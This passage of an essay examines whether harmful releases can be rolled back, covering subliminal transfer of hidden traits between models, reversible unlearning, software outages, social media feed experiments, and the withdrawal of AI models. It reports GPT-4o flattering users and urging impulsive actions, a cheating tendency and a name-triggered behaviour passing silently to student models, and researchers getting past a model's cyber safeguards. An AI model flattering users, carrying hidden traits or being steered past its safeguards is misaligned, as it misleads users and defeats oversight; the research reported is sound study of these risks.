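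Later work found the boundary less sharp. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran many trials with small models, varying how closely the teacher and student were related. They counted how often the student showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every comparison student trained on a neutral model's numbers.

| How teacher and student were related | Trials above every comparison student | Median rise in preference in those trials |
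|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer therefore occurs between unrelated models, but it is usually slight. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes transfer as most consistent within one model family, though it can occur across families when the training questions cover many subjects. The risk from a withdrawn open-weight model is concentrated in its descendants, because developers who adapt a popular model often start from the same base weights, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that share them.

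Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues regard the effect as a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. In their tests the effect faded if the add-on was too small or too large and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers about favourite animals when it had the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to its 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, although their model was tiny by current standards. The dependence on instructions is reassuring about everyday use, but it makes it harder to check that a trait has gone, because a test with the wrong instructions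 would miss it.

Cloud's team had acknowledged that favourite animals are simple traits. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex ones. A student trained on its teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8% correct, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The researchers also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's number lists answered in French to 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's. In chess games that a model could win only by cheating, a cheating teacher's student tried to cheat 58.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

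All these students fell short of their teachers, and Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Some of the results, including the chess one, relied on showing the student the teacher's probabilities for each next word, as well as the words the teacher chose. Anyone with the weights can calculate those probabilities, but people who copy a hosted model through its normal interface usually see much less, so hidden traits probably transfer more easily from an open-weight model.

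### Removing data from a trained model

A developer that can't recall a model might at least remove what made it harmful. But a trained model contains no list of the facts it has learned. Training on one document slightly changes a great many weights, and later documents change them again. The certain method is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted data, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Cheaper methods, called unlearning, adjust the finished model, typically by training it to give wrong or empty answers on the chosen subject.

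These methods can hide knowledge without removing it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retaught them some of those facts, chosen so that none helped a model guess the others. This restored 88% of the models' original accuracy on the facts that were not retaught, which should have stayed lost if the information had been removed. A developer who tested such a model only by asking it questions would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

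*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a 2025 paper by Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues, confirmed that unlearning can be undone and offered a partial solution. The researchers first trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, which is roughly the best result ordinary unlearning could achieve. The imitator behaved correctly, but a little further training brought the old abilities back. They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of an unlearned one. It learned the good behaviour without the hidden abilities and was much harder to retrain in them. A variant that partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting afresh resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computation.

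Cloud also co-authored this paper, and its results fit the owl experiments, since a student that starts from unrelated weights picks up little beyond what its teacher shows. The strongest results came from small models on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, so the saving at the scale of a commercial model is uncertain. Even a perfect method would help only people who run the cleaned version. The LLaMA weights that leaked in March 2023 have not changed, and anyone who prefers the old model can keep it.

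## Software and platform features: restoring the code, not the situation

Meta could not recall LLaMA because the files were on other people's machines. A company that runs software on its own servers controls the copy that everyone uses, so if a change goes badly it can often restore the old version within minutes. Software firms do this routinely, so rollback claims should hold here if they hold anywhere.

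### Two-way doors and feature flags

The best-known statement of the belief comes from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. In the company's letter to shareholders for 2015, he compared decisions to doors. Managers who go through a one-way door and dislike what they find "can't get back", so they should decide slowly and consult widely. He thought most decisions are two-way doors, and that individuals or small groups should make them quickly. He worried that large companies use the slow process for everything and stop experimenting. He mentioned the opposite mistake, rushing irreversible decisions, only in a footnote, because he thought companies that do so habitually go extinct before they get large. That is true of mistakes that ruin the company, but a company can easily survive a mistake that harms its users instead.

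In Amazon's letter the next year, Bezos asked of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" His successor, Andy Jassy, went further in the letter for 2024, writing that after a bad two-way decision, managers can "revert to where you were, and there are few (if any) ramifications". Bezos had claimed only that people wouldn't have to live with the consequences for long, while Jassy claimed they could restore the earlier situation. Both men were writing publicly about decisions in general, so neither made a promise about any particular product. Their advice matters here because managers who follow it will check a decision lightly if it looks reversible, and they have to judge that before the release.

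Much of the confidence in software rollback rests on feature flags, which are settings a program checks to decide whether to run new code or old. An operator can change a flag in seconds without shipping a new release, or turn a feature on for 1% of users and watch what happens before going further. Developers of hosted AI models can send users back to an earlier version in a similar way. But a flag controls only which code runs next. Switching it back restores the earlier situation only if the old code still works as it used to, the affected machines can still receive the change, and the users have not changed in the meantime.

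### Knight Capital: old code and new orders

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, reconstructs the events.

The fault was in a program called SMARS, which took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled them. It went wrong in stages:

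1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was full. Nobody retested Power Peg, which would now never know when to stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's old flag.
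4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the SMARS servers in batches, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require anyone to check, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers ran the new code correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent out child orders without stopping.

Knight's staff tried to find the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural step since the trouble had started the morning that code came into use. But incoming orders still had the flag set to "yes", which triggered the old Power Peg code on those servers. That code had been harmless in July only because no orders were triggering it. If Knight's system spread the orders evenly, the share going to faulty code would have risen from one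 in eight to all of them. The SEC found that the removal made the problem worse, but gave no figure for the extra loss.

In all, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. No change to the code could reverse those trades, because each had a buyer or seller on the other side. According to Finextra, investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco. It also paid the SEC a $12 million penalty.

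There is no evidence that anyone at Knight promised that the new code could be safely removed. Staff seem to have assumed it without saying so, and the evidence that they relied on this assumption is unusually good because they acted on it during an emergency. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the losses from growing, but Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to do so. It had also missed a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read messages of that type.

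Knight had tested one of its fallbacks the previous October. After a weekend disaster recovery exercise, one trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not check whether others had similar gaps. Testing a rollback is still the right advice, but the test needs its own safeguards.

### CrowdStrike: a fast withdrawal and a slow recovery

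CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sells a program called Falcon that runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. The company regularly sends Falcon small configuration files that describe new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out one that made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike reverted the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

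The withdrawal itself worked very well. Computers that connected after 05:27 received a good file and had no trouble. But a computer that already had the bad file crashed when Falcon read it, and many crashed again each time they restarted. These machines had to stay running long enough to download the good file. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), sent to customers that day, advised them to restart the machine to give it a chance to do so, preferably with a network cable, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to start the machine in a repair mode, find and delete one file, and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need its recovery key.

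Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If each repair took ten minutes, fixing them all by hand would have required about 1.4 million hours. The real figure was lower because some machines recovered after a restart and cloud companies found ways to automate the fix. Microsoft still sent hundreds of engineers to help customers.

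By the evening of 29 July, more than ten days after the revert, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was close to complete. Takata's recalls have not reached that level in more than a decade. The owner of a crashed computer knows about the fault at once and badly wants it fixed, whereas a driver with a bad inflator notices nothing. Neither the revert nor the repairs restored the working days that customers had lost.

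There is no public evidence that CrowdStrike had told customers it could undo a bad file of this kind, or that it had counted on doing so. In its own review, CrowdStrike attributed its confidence to testing: it had stress-tested this type of file in March, four earlier files of the same type had worked, and an automatic checker, which had a bug, had passed the new one. The entry is therefore "no rollback claim", although the episode shows how little a quick revert can guarantee.

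CrowdStrike had a more careful process, but only for new versions of Falcon itself. The company tested those on its own computers, then with early adopters, before offering them to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to configuration files, so customers who had deliberately stayed behind still received the bad file if they were running version 7.11, released in February, or later.

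After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such files in stages and let customers choose when to take them, and it listed "rollback testing" among its planned improvements. The staged release is probably the most valuable of these changes. If the bad file had gone to 1% of machines first, the same 78 minutes would have produced about 85,000 crashes instead of 8.5 million.

### Switching off X's feed algorithm

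A social media company can usually roll back a feature without any of these technical problems. But if the feature has changed what people want or whom they listen to, they will use the restored platform differently than they did before.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on X (formerly Twitter), reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, X's users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The default, algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X was not involved in the study.

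Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table compares people who were switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
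| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All of the changes in the first column, and none in the second, are statistically significant. The estimates in the second column are more precise because they cover 3,759 people rather than 1,206. If switching the algorithm off had undone its effects on political opinion, the experiment should have detected it.

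Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the shifts count as small by the usual statistical conventions but appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

The result was probably lopsided because the algorithm changed whom people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, 3% more liberal posts, and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People newly switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, this altered their chronological feeds too. The researchers calculated that those feeds would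 now show 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout. A user who switched back would therefore have posts sorted as before, but from a changed list of accounts.

That last comparison depends on the few hundred people who ran the extension, so the 60% is a rough figure. The study also never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same person. The people who lost it had mostly used it before the study began, for however long, and the people who gained it had earlier chosen to change X's default. Matching the two groups on age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference between them. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that less visible traits, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it.

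In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), several outside experts praised the study but warned against generalising from it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist in Rome, thought the algorithm was promoting whatever drew the most engagement, which happened to be conservative in America that summer. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist in Madrid, noted that nobody knows whether the effect lasts. For a rollback this is the most important unknown, because people may gradually drop accounts that no longer interest them. X could perhaps speed that up, since it probably has records of which accounts a user first saw through the algorithm and could offer to remove them. Unlike changing the feed back, this would be a form of repair.

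### When switching back has no effect

An earlier study had pointed towards the opposite conclusion. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw noticeably different political content and used the platforms less, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. From this result alone, one could reasonably conclude that the algorithm had never affected politics much.

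If switching off an algorithm has no effect, the algorithm may have been harmless, but the X experiment shows that it may also have changed people early in a way that lasts. The null result fits both explanations equally well. A company can safely ignore a harmless feature, but it should have tested an irreversible one much more carefully before release. Guess and colleagues could not easily have separated the two explanations, because by 2020 nearly everyone on the platforms they studied had used an algorithmic feed for years. To tell them apart, a company would need to keep a randomly chosen group of users off a feature from the start and later compare them with people who had it and then lost it. The company cannot create this group after the feature has reached every user.

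Leaving a platform can have a larger effect than changing its feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. People who leave no longer see any of the accounts they followed there, while those who only change the feed still see some of them.

These experiments may understate what a full withdrawal could achieve, because they changed the feed for individual users while everyone else kept the usual one. Politicians, activists and newspapers went on writing for the algorithm. If a platform switched it off for everyone, some of them would probably change what they post, which would change each user's feed further. Nobody has tested this on a large platform with a control group.

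### Twitter's retweet prompt

Twitter changed retweeting for all users in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. Until then, users could share a post by pressing the retweet button and tapping once more. Now the button opened a box inviting them to add a comment first, though they could leave it empty. The company hoped this would make people think before sharing. MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) reported on 12 November that Twitter had introduced the prompt as a temporary measure but would keep it for now.

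Twitter (2020) published its results the same day. Plain retweets had fallen by 23% and quote tweets, which add a comment, had risen by 26%, while the two together had fallen by 20%. These percentages are consistent only if quote tweets made up about 6% of shares before the change. So for every 100 earlier shares, the prompt led people to make 22 fewer plain retweets (from about 94 to 72) and only 2 more quote tweets (from about 6 to 8).

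On 16 December Twitter withdrew the prompt, saying that the extra comments added little, since 45% of them were a single word and 70% were shorter than 25 characters. The change had failed by that measure, although a month earlier the company had credited it with slowing misleading posts by reducing sharing overall. Twitter announced that retweeting would be "returning to the way it was before" (NDTV, 2020). This promise covered only how the button worked, and Twitter kept it that day.

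This rollback seems to have worked. The prompt had been in place for about two months, few people can have come to depend on it, and it left nothing behind on users' computers. Twitter does not appear to have published figures on whether sharing returned to its old level, so even here there is evidence only that the code was restored. The prompt was also an attempt to partly undo an older change. Twitter had offered a retweet button since 2009, and the experiment showed how much sharing depended on being nearly effortless. Removing the prompt was much easier for the company than giving up the easy sharing its users had been used to for eleven years.

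On 12 November Twitter had also restored a feature, paused before the election, that recommended posts liked by people a user followed. It found no statistically significant change in how much misinformation people saw during the pause, but users discovered fewer new accounts. This agrees with the findings on X. If recommendations affect what people see mainly by leading them to accounts that they then follow, a pause of a few weeks slows new follows but leaves existing ones in place. Twitter's figures can't confirm this explanation, because a short pause might also have no effect if the recommendations had never spread much misinformation.

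### Why people stay on platforms they would pay to remove

Anyone who dislikes what a platform has done to them can close their account, seemingly without needing anyone else to act. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested whether leaving returns people to where they were before. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To discourage guessing, they told students that they would draw an offer at random and pay only those whose stated price was no higher than the offer. A student who named a false price could therefore miss out on money or end up with a deal they did not want.

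The students priced three situations. The table gives the averages for people who already used the platform.

| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student, while everyone else stays | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student, after other students taking part on campus have also been asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All students taking part on campus, including this one | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

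The bottom row shows that the average TikTok user would rather nobody on campus had the app, even though the top row alone suggests that it is worth a good deal to its users. In both rows the student spends four weeks without TikTok, and the only difference is whether the other students have it. That difference is worth $79 to the average TikTok user ($55 plus $24), and the equivalent figure for Instagram is $53. Closing an account does not bring back the situation before TikTok existed, because nobody else had it then, whereas a student who deletes it now misses out on something other students still use.

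As with dicamba, each new user seems to make things worse for non-users. The students' own explanations support this. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that among users who wanted the platform gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for using it. Entertainment, information and addiction came up less often.

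The researchers checked whether students simply disliked technology by asking them the same questions about map apps. The students valued these apps positively even when everyone would lose them, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The results have some weaknesses. Only about half of the students who started the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study (57% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram), and those who agreed may have been unusually keen to quit. The researchers told students that the campus-wide version would go ahead only if they recruited two thirds of the university, and Instagram participants put the chance of that at about 45%. Students who thought it more likely gave the platform an even lower value, so the doubt probably made the result look milder than it was. On a simpler question, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without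 it, although 60% put a negative value on it in the pricing exercise. Some may have wanted a month off together without wanting TikTok to disappear.

One of the researchers told Marketplace that people would be better off if they all stopped together, but that this is very hard to arrange. The platform's owner could easily do this by switching off a feature or the whole service for everybody at once. However, the figures it normally watches, such as how many people open the app and for how long, reflect choices each user makes while everyone else is still there, so they correspond to the $55 and not the $24. A company that relied on these figures could keep a feature that most of its users would pay to have removed.

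## Withdrawing an AI model its developer hosts

A developer that hosts an AI model can change it for everyone at once or switch it off, much as the owner of a social media platform can with a feature. Developers rely on this when they release a model before they know everything it can do. In the cases below, developers were able to change or withdraw the model each time they tried. The problems were users' attachment to a model and disagreement about when to withdraw one.

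### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued for hosting in *Structured Access* (2022). A trained model is both a file and a tool, and publishing its weights gives away both. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the tool through a website or an API, an interface that other companies' programs use to send requests to the model.

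A developer that hosts its model can choose who uses it and for what, watch for misuse, block accounts and revoke any capability that turns out to be unsafe. A developer that has released the model file can do none of this. Shevlane thought this mattered because a technology's effects are hard to forecast before release and can change afterwards, for instance when a complementary technology appears. Hosting is in effect an answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because the developer can still easily change the model while people are learning what harm it does.

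A developer that hosts its own model can reliably withdraw it, and has no copies to recover as long as nobody steals the weights. Withdrawal does not repair harm the model has caused. Users also keep what the model has already written for them and can train other models on it, which Shevlane proposed to limit with quotas on queries.

AI companies assume in their own documentation that they can withdraw a model. OpenAI's API documentation lists "shutdown" as the last stage of a model's life, after which the standard API no longer accepts requests for it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns customers that requests to a retired model fail, and promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires. Customers evidently don't doubt that the company can withdraw a model, and mainly want warning before it does. More than one company can also control when a model is withdrawn. Amazon's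 Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud services offer Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and set their own retirement dates.

Shevlane acknowledged the objection that this gives the developer a lot of power. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argued that when everybody has a copy, each person can use the tool freely but has no say over how others use it. Neither answer is much help to a user who wants a model to stay available.

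### The update OpenAI took back

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

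By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, ChatGPT's users did not have to repair anything themselves.

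Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company went ahead because a small trial group liked it. Its launch checks included no test for flattery. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' immediate approval was weak evidence of whether the new version was good for them, a problem platforms also face when they judge a feature by its usage figures.

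It is less certain that the restored version was sound. OpenAI called it "more balanced", but that only compares it with the version it had withdrawn. eWeek traced the flattery to an earlier update of 27 March, and if that is right, the restored version already had some of the fault. In a later and fuller account, OpenAI blamed the changes made in April, and that account is probably the better guide to what users noticed that week. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so the restored version had not passed one either, and a rollback brings back any undetected faults in the earlier version.

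Neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions any attempt to reach people who had acted on the model's advice.

### Removed, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. The company presented the change as ordinary technical progress, but within hours thousands of users were protesting, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought the model back as an option within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

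OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for the next six months but limited its use. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models partway through a conversation that turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. This was a partial withdrawal, covering the kind of conversation in which people were most likely to become attached to the model.

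The final notice came on 29 January 2026 and gave users 15 days. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred the model's warmth. It had since made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and added controls for adjusting their warmth. It also wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

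At 500 million users, 0.1% is half a million people. The percentage is low partly because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers, not as the default. Protest was heavier in February than at any other time in Wu's data, which run from August 2025 to March 2026, but OpenAI still went ahead with the withdrawal on 13 February.

Programmers could still use the model through the API, though not in the form ChatGPT users knew. OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT on 17 February. Wu notes that OpenAI never issued a fixed copy of that version, so the newest fixed copy left dated from November 2024. The oldest version was due to be removed on 23 October 2026. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), the model leaves the API altogether on 14 January 2027, 17 months after OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT.

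Some users are still campaigning for GPT-4o. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report from October, describes a campaigner's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. The campaigner complained that OpenAI treats the model as obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to withhold permanently. If OpenAI agreed to the proposal, the people who miss GPT-4o could keep it, and nobody could withdraw it again.

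### Attachment as a form of lock-in

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English #Keep4o posts from the nine days around the August removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its loss "a huge blow".

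Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. This suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model caused some of the anger, apart from the loss itself.

Wu's study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them.

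Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, about ten posts each, and people who join a campaign object most strongly. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts into categories. The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning, as well as English speakers who complained only about uneven performance.

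*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. That fits many of the posts, but not the complaints of people whose work had suffered. Grief and lost capability are also hard to separate when the same person complains of both.

Arthur's lock-in depends on other people adopting the same technology, but a chatbot can become more valuable to one person because that person keeps using it. They learn its quirks, write prompts that suit it and build up a history with it. A replacement may do better on every benchmark, but the user has to start again without any of this. Switching therefore becomes harder the more they use the model.

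The lock-in also differs from the dicamba farmers' because attached users don't control whether the model stays available. They can keep it in service only by persuading its developer, as they did in August but not in February. By February, OpenAI had given notice, most users had moved, and the replacements had gained some of the qualities people missed. Nobody knows how much each of these contributed, and OpenAI may simply have been better prepared for the protest the second time.

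The traits that made GPT-4o a worry may also have made users attached to it. Wu reports that OpenAI described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. A model that comforts and agrees with people is likely to win loyal users who will oppose its removal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who treats this as a safety concern in its own right. However, people can also value a warm manner for good reasons, and OpenAI accepted this when it built warmth into the later models. Still, anyone planning to withdraw a model for fostering dependence should expect dependent users to object, and should expect more of them the longer the withdrawal is delayed.

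### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: switched off the same day

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend important software.

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) quotes the order as suspending access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable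 way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that day.

Shevlane had imagined developers granting or refusing access user by user. That requires knowing the relevant fact about each user. Anthropic did not know which users were foreign nationals, so the only way it could restrict access immediately was to cut off everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and have the model find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought this far too little to justify "recalling a commercial model" used by hundreds of millions of people. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension did little to hinder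 attackers. Anthropic also argued that no known safeguard resists every such trick, so applying the same standard to other models would stop nearly all new releases.

The government feared that hostile actors would get round the model's safeguards, and a suspension does far less harm if it is easy to reverse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return as soon as possible. Officials could act on thin evidence because they could soon lift the suspension if they were wrong. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

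Anthropic apparently could have withdrawn Fable earlier but chose not to. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. Relations with the government were already poor because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Hosting a model guarantees that its developer can withdraw it, but someone still has to decide to, and the developer has commercial and sometimes good technical reasons to refuse.

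### What customers lost and what they got back

Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and cheaper model. *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, one developer's account, says that moving automated work to Opus 4.8 stalled none of the developer's projects. The account needs some caution, because it says Fable disappeared six days after the developer began using it for real work, although the model had been public for only three days. Nobody seems to have surveyed customers, so the evidence that they coped is a handful of reports and the absence of any well-known failure.

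Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice did not protect customers because it applies only to planned retirements. A company cannot promise always to give customers two months' warning and also promise to switch off a dangerous model at once.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, first on Anthropic's own services and then on those of the cloud companies. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity.

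Fable came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspect ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records complaints that the model answered basic biology questions less freely and did less on coding tasks. Bove described the return as a reset to the situation before the government stepped in. That description was accurate enough for many users, but the service they got back was more restricted.

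### What three days contributed

The June suspension worked as a withdrawal. The same kind of switch had worked badly for OpenAI in August 2025, when the company reversed itself in a day. Acting early may explain some of the difference, but how much is unclear.

| Withdrawal | Time since release | Notice | What users fell back on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025 | 4 days | None | The version they had used the week before | Held |
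| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | Too little for users to prepare | GPT-5, released that day | Reversed in about a day |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | GPT-5.2, which most people already used | Held |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Opus 4.8 and other Claude models | Held until the government lifted the order |

Three days was too short for most customers to rebuild their work around Fable or forget how they had worked without it, and the fallback was a model many had used earlier that week. People who lost the April update of GPT-4o also went back to a familiar model, but those who lost GPT-4o itself in August had to switch to one that was new to everyone. Withdrawing a model can be a true rollback within days of release, but after a year it usually means moving people to something else.

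The early timing was probably not the only reason, however. Many of Fable's customers used it for programming, where replacing one model with another is easier than in a friendship. Officials said publicly that the block might be temporary. Protest also could not have worked as it did in August, because Anthropic was not free to restore the model. And Fable had spread widely within three days, so the suspension was early only in the sense that little depended on the model yet. These four cases are not enough to separate the effects, and no developer is likely to switch off a model suddenly after a year as an experiment.

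Acting early also works only against harms that appear early. OpenAI noticed the flattery within three days because it was blatant, and Amazon's researchers were looking for a way past Fable's safeguards. Emotional reliance developed over months, and OpenAI took months to recognise it. A developer that watches closely in the first week will catch the early problems while withdrawal is easy, but may learn of the slower ones only when people have come to depend on the model.

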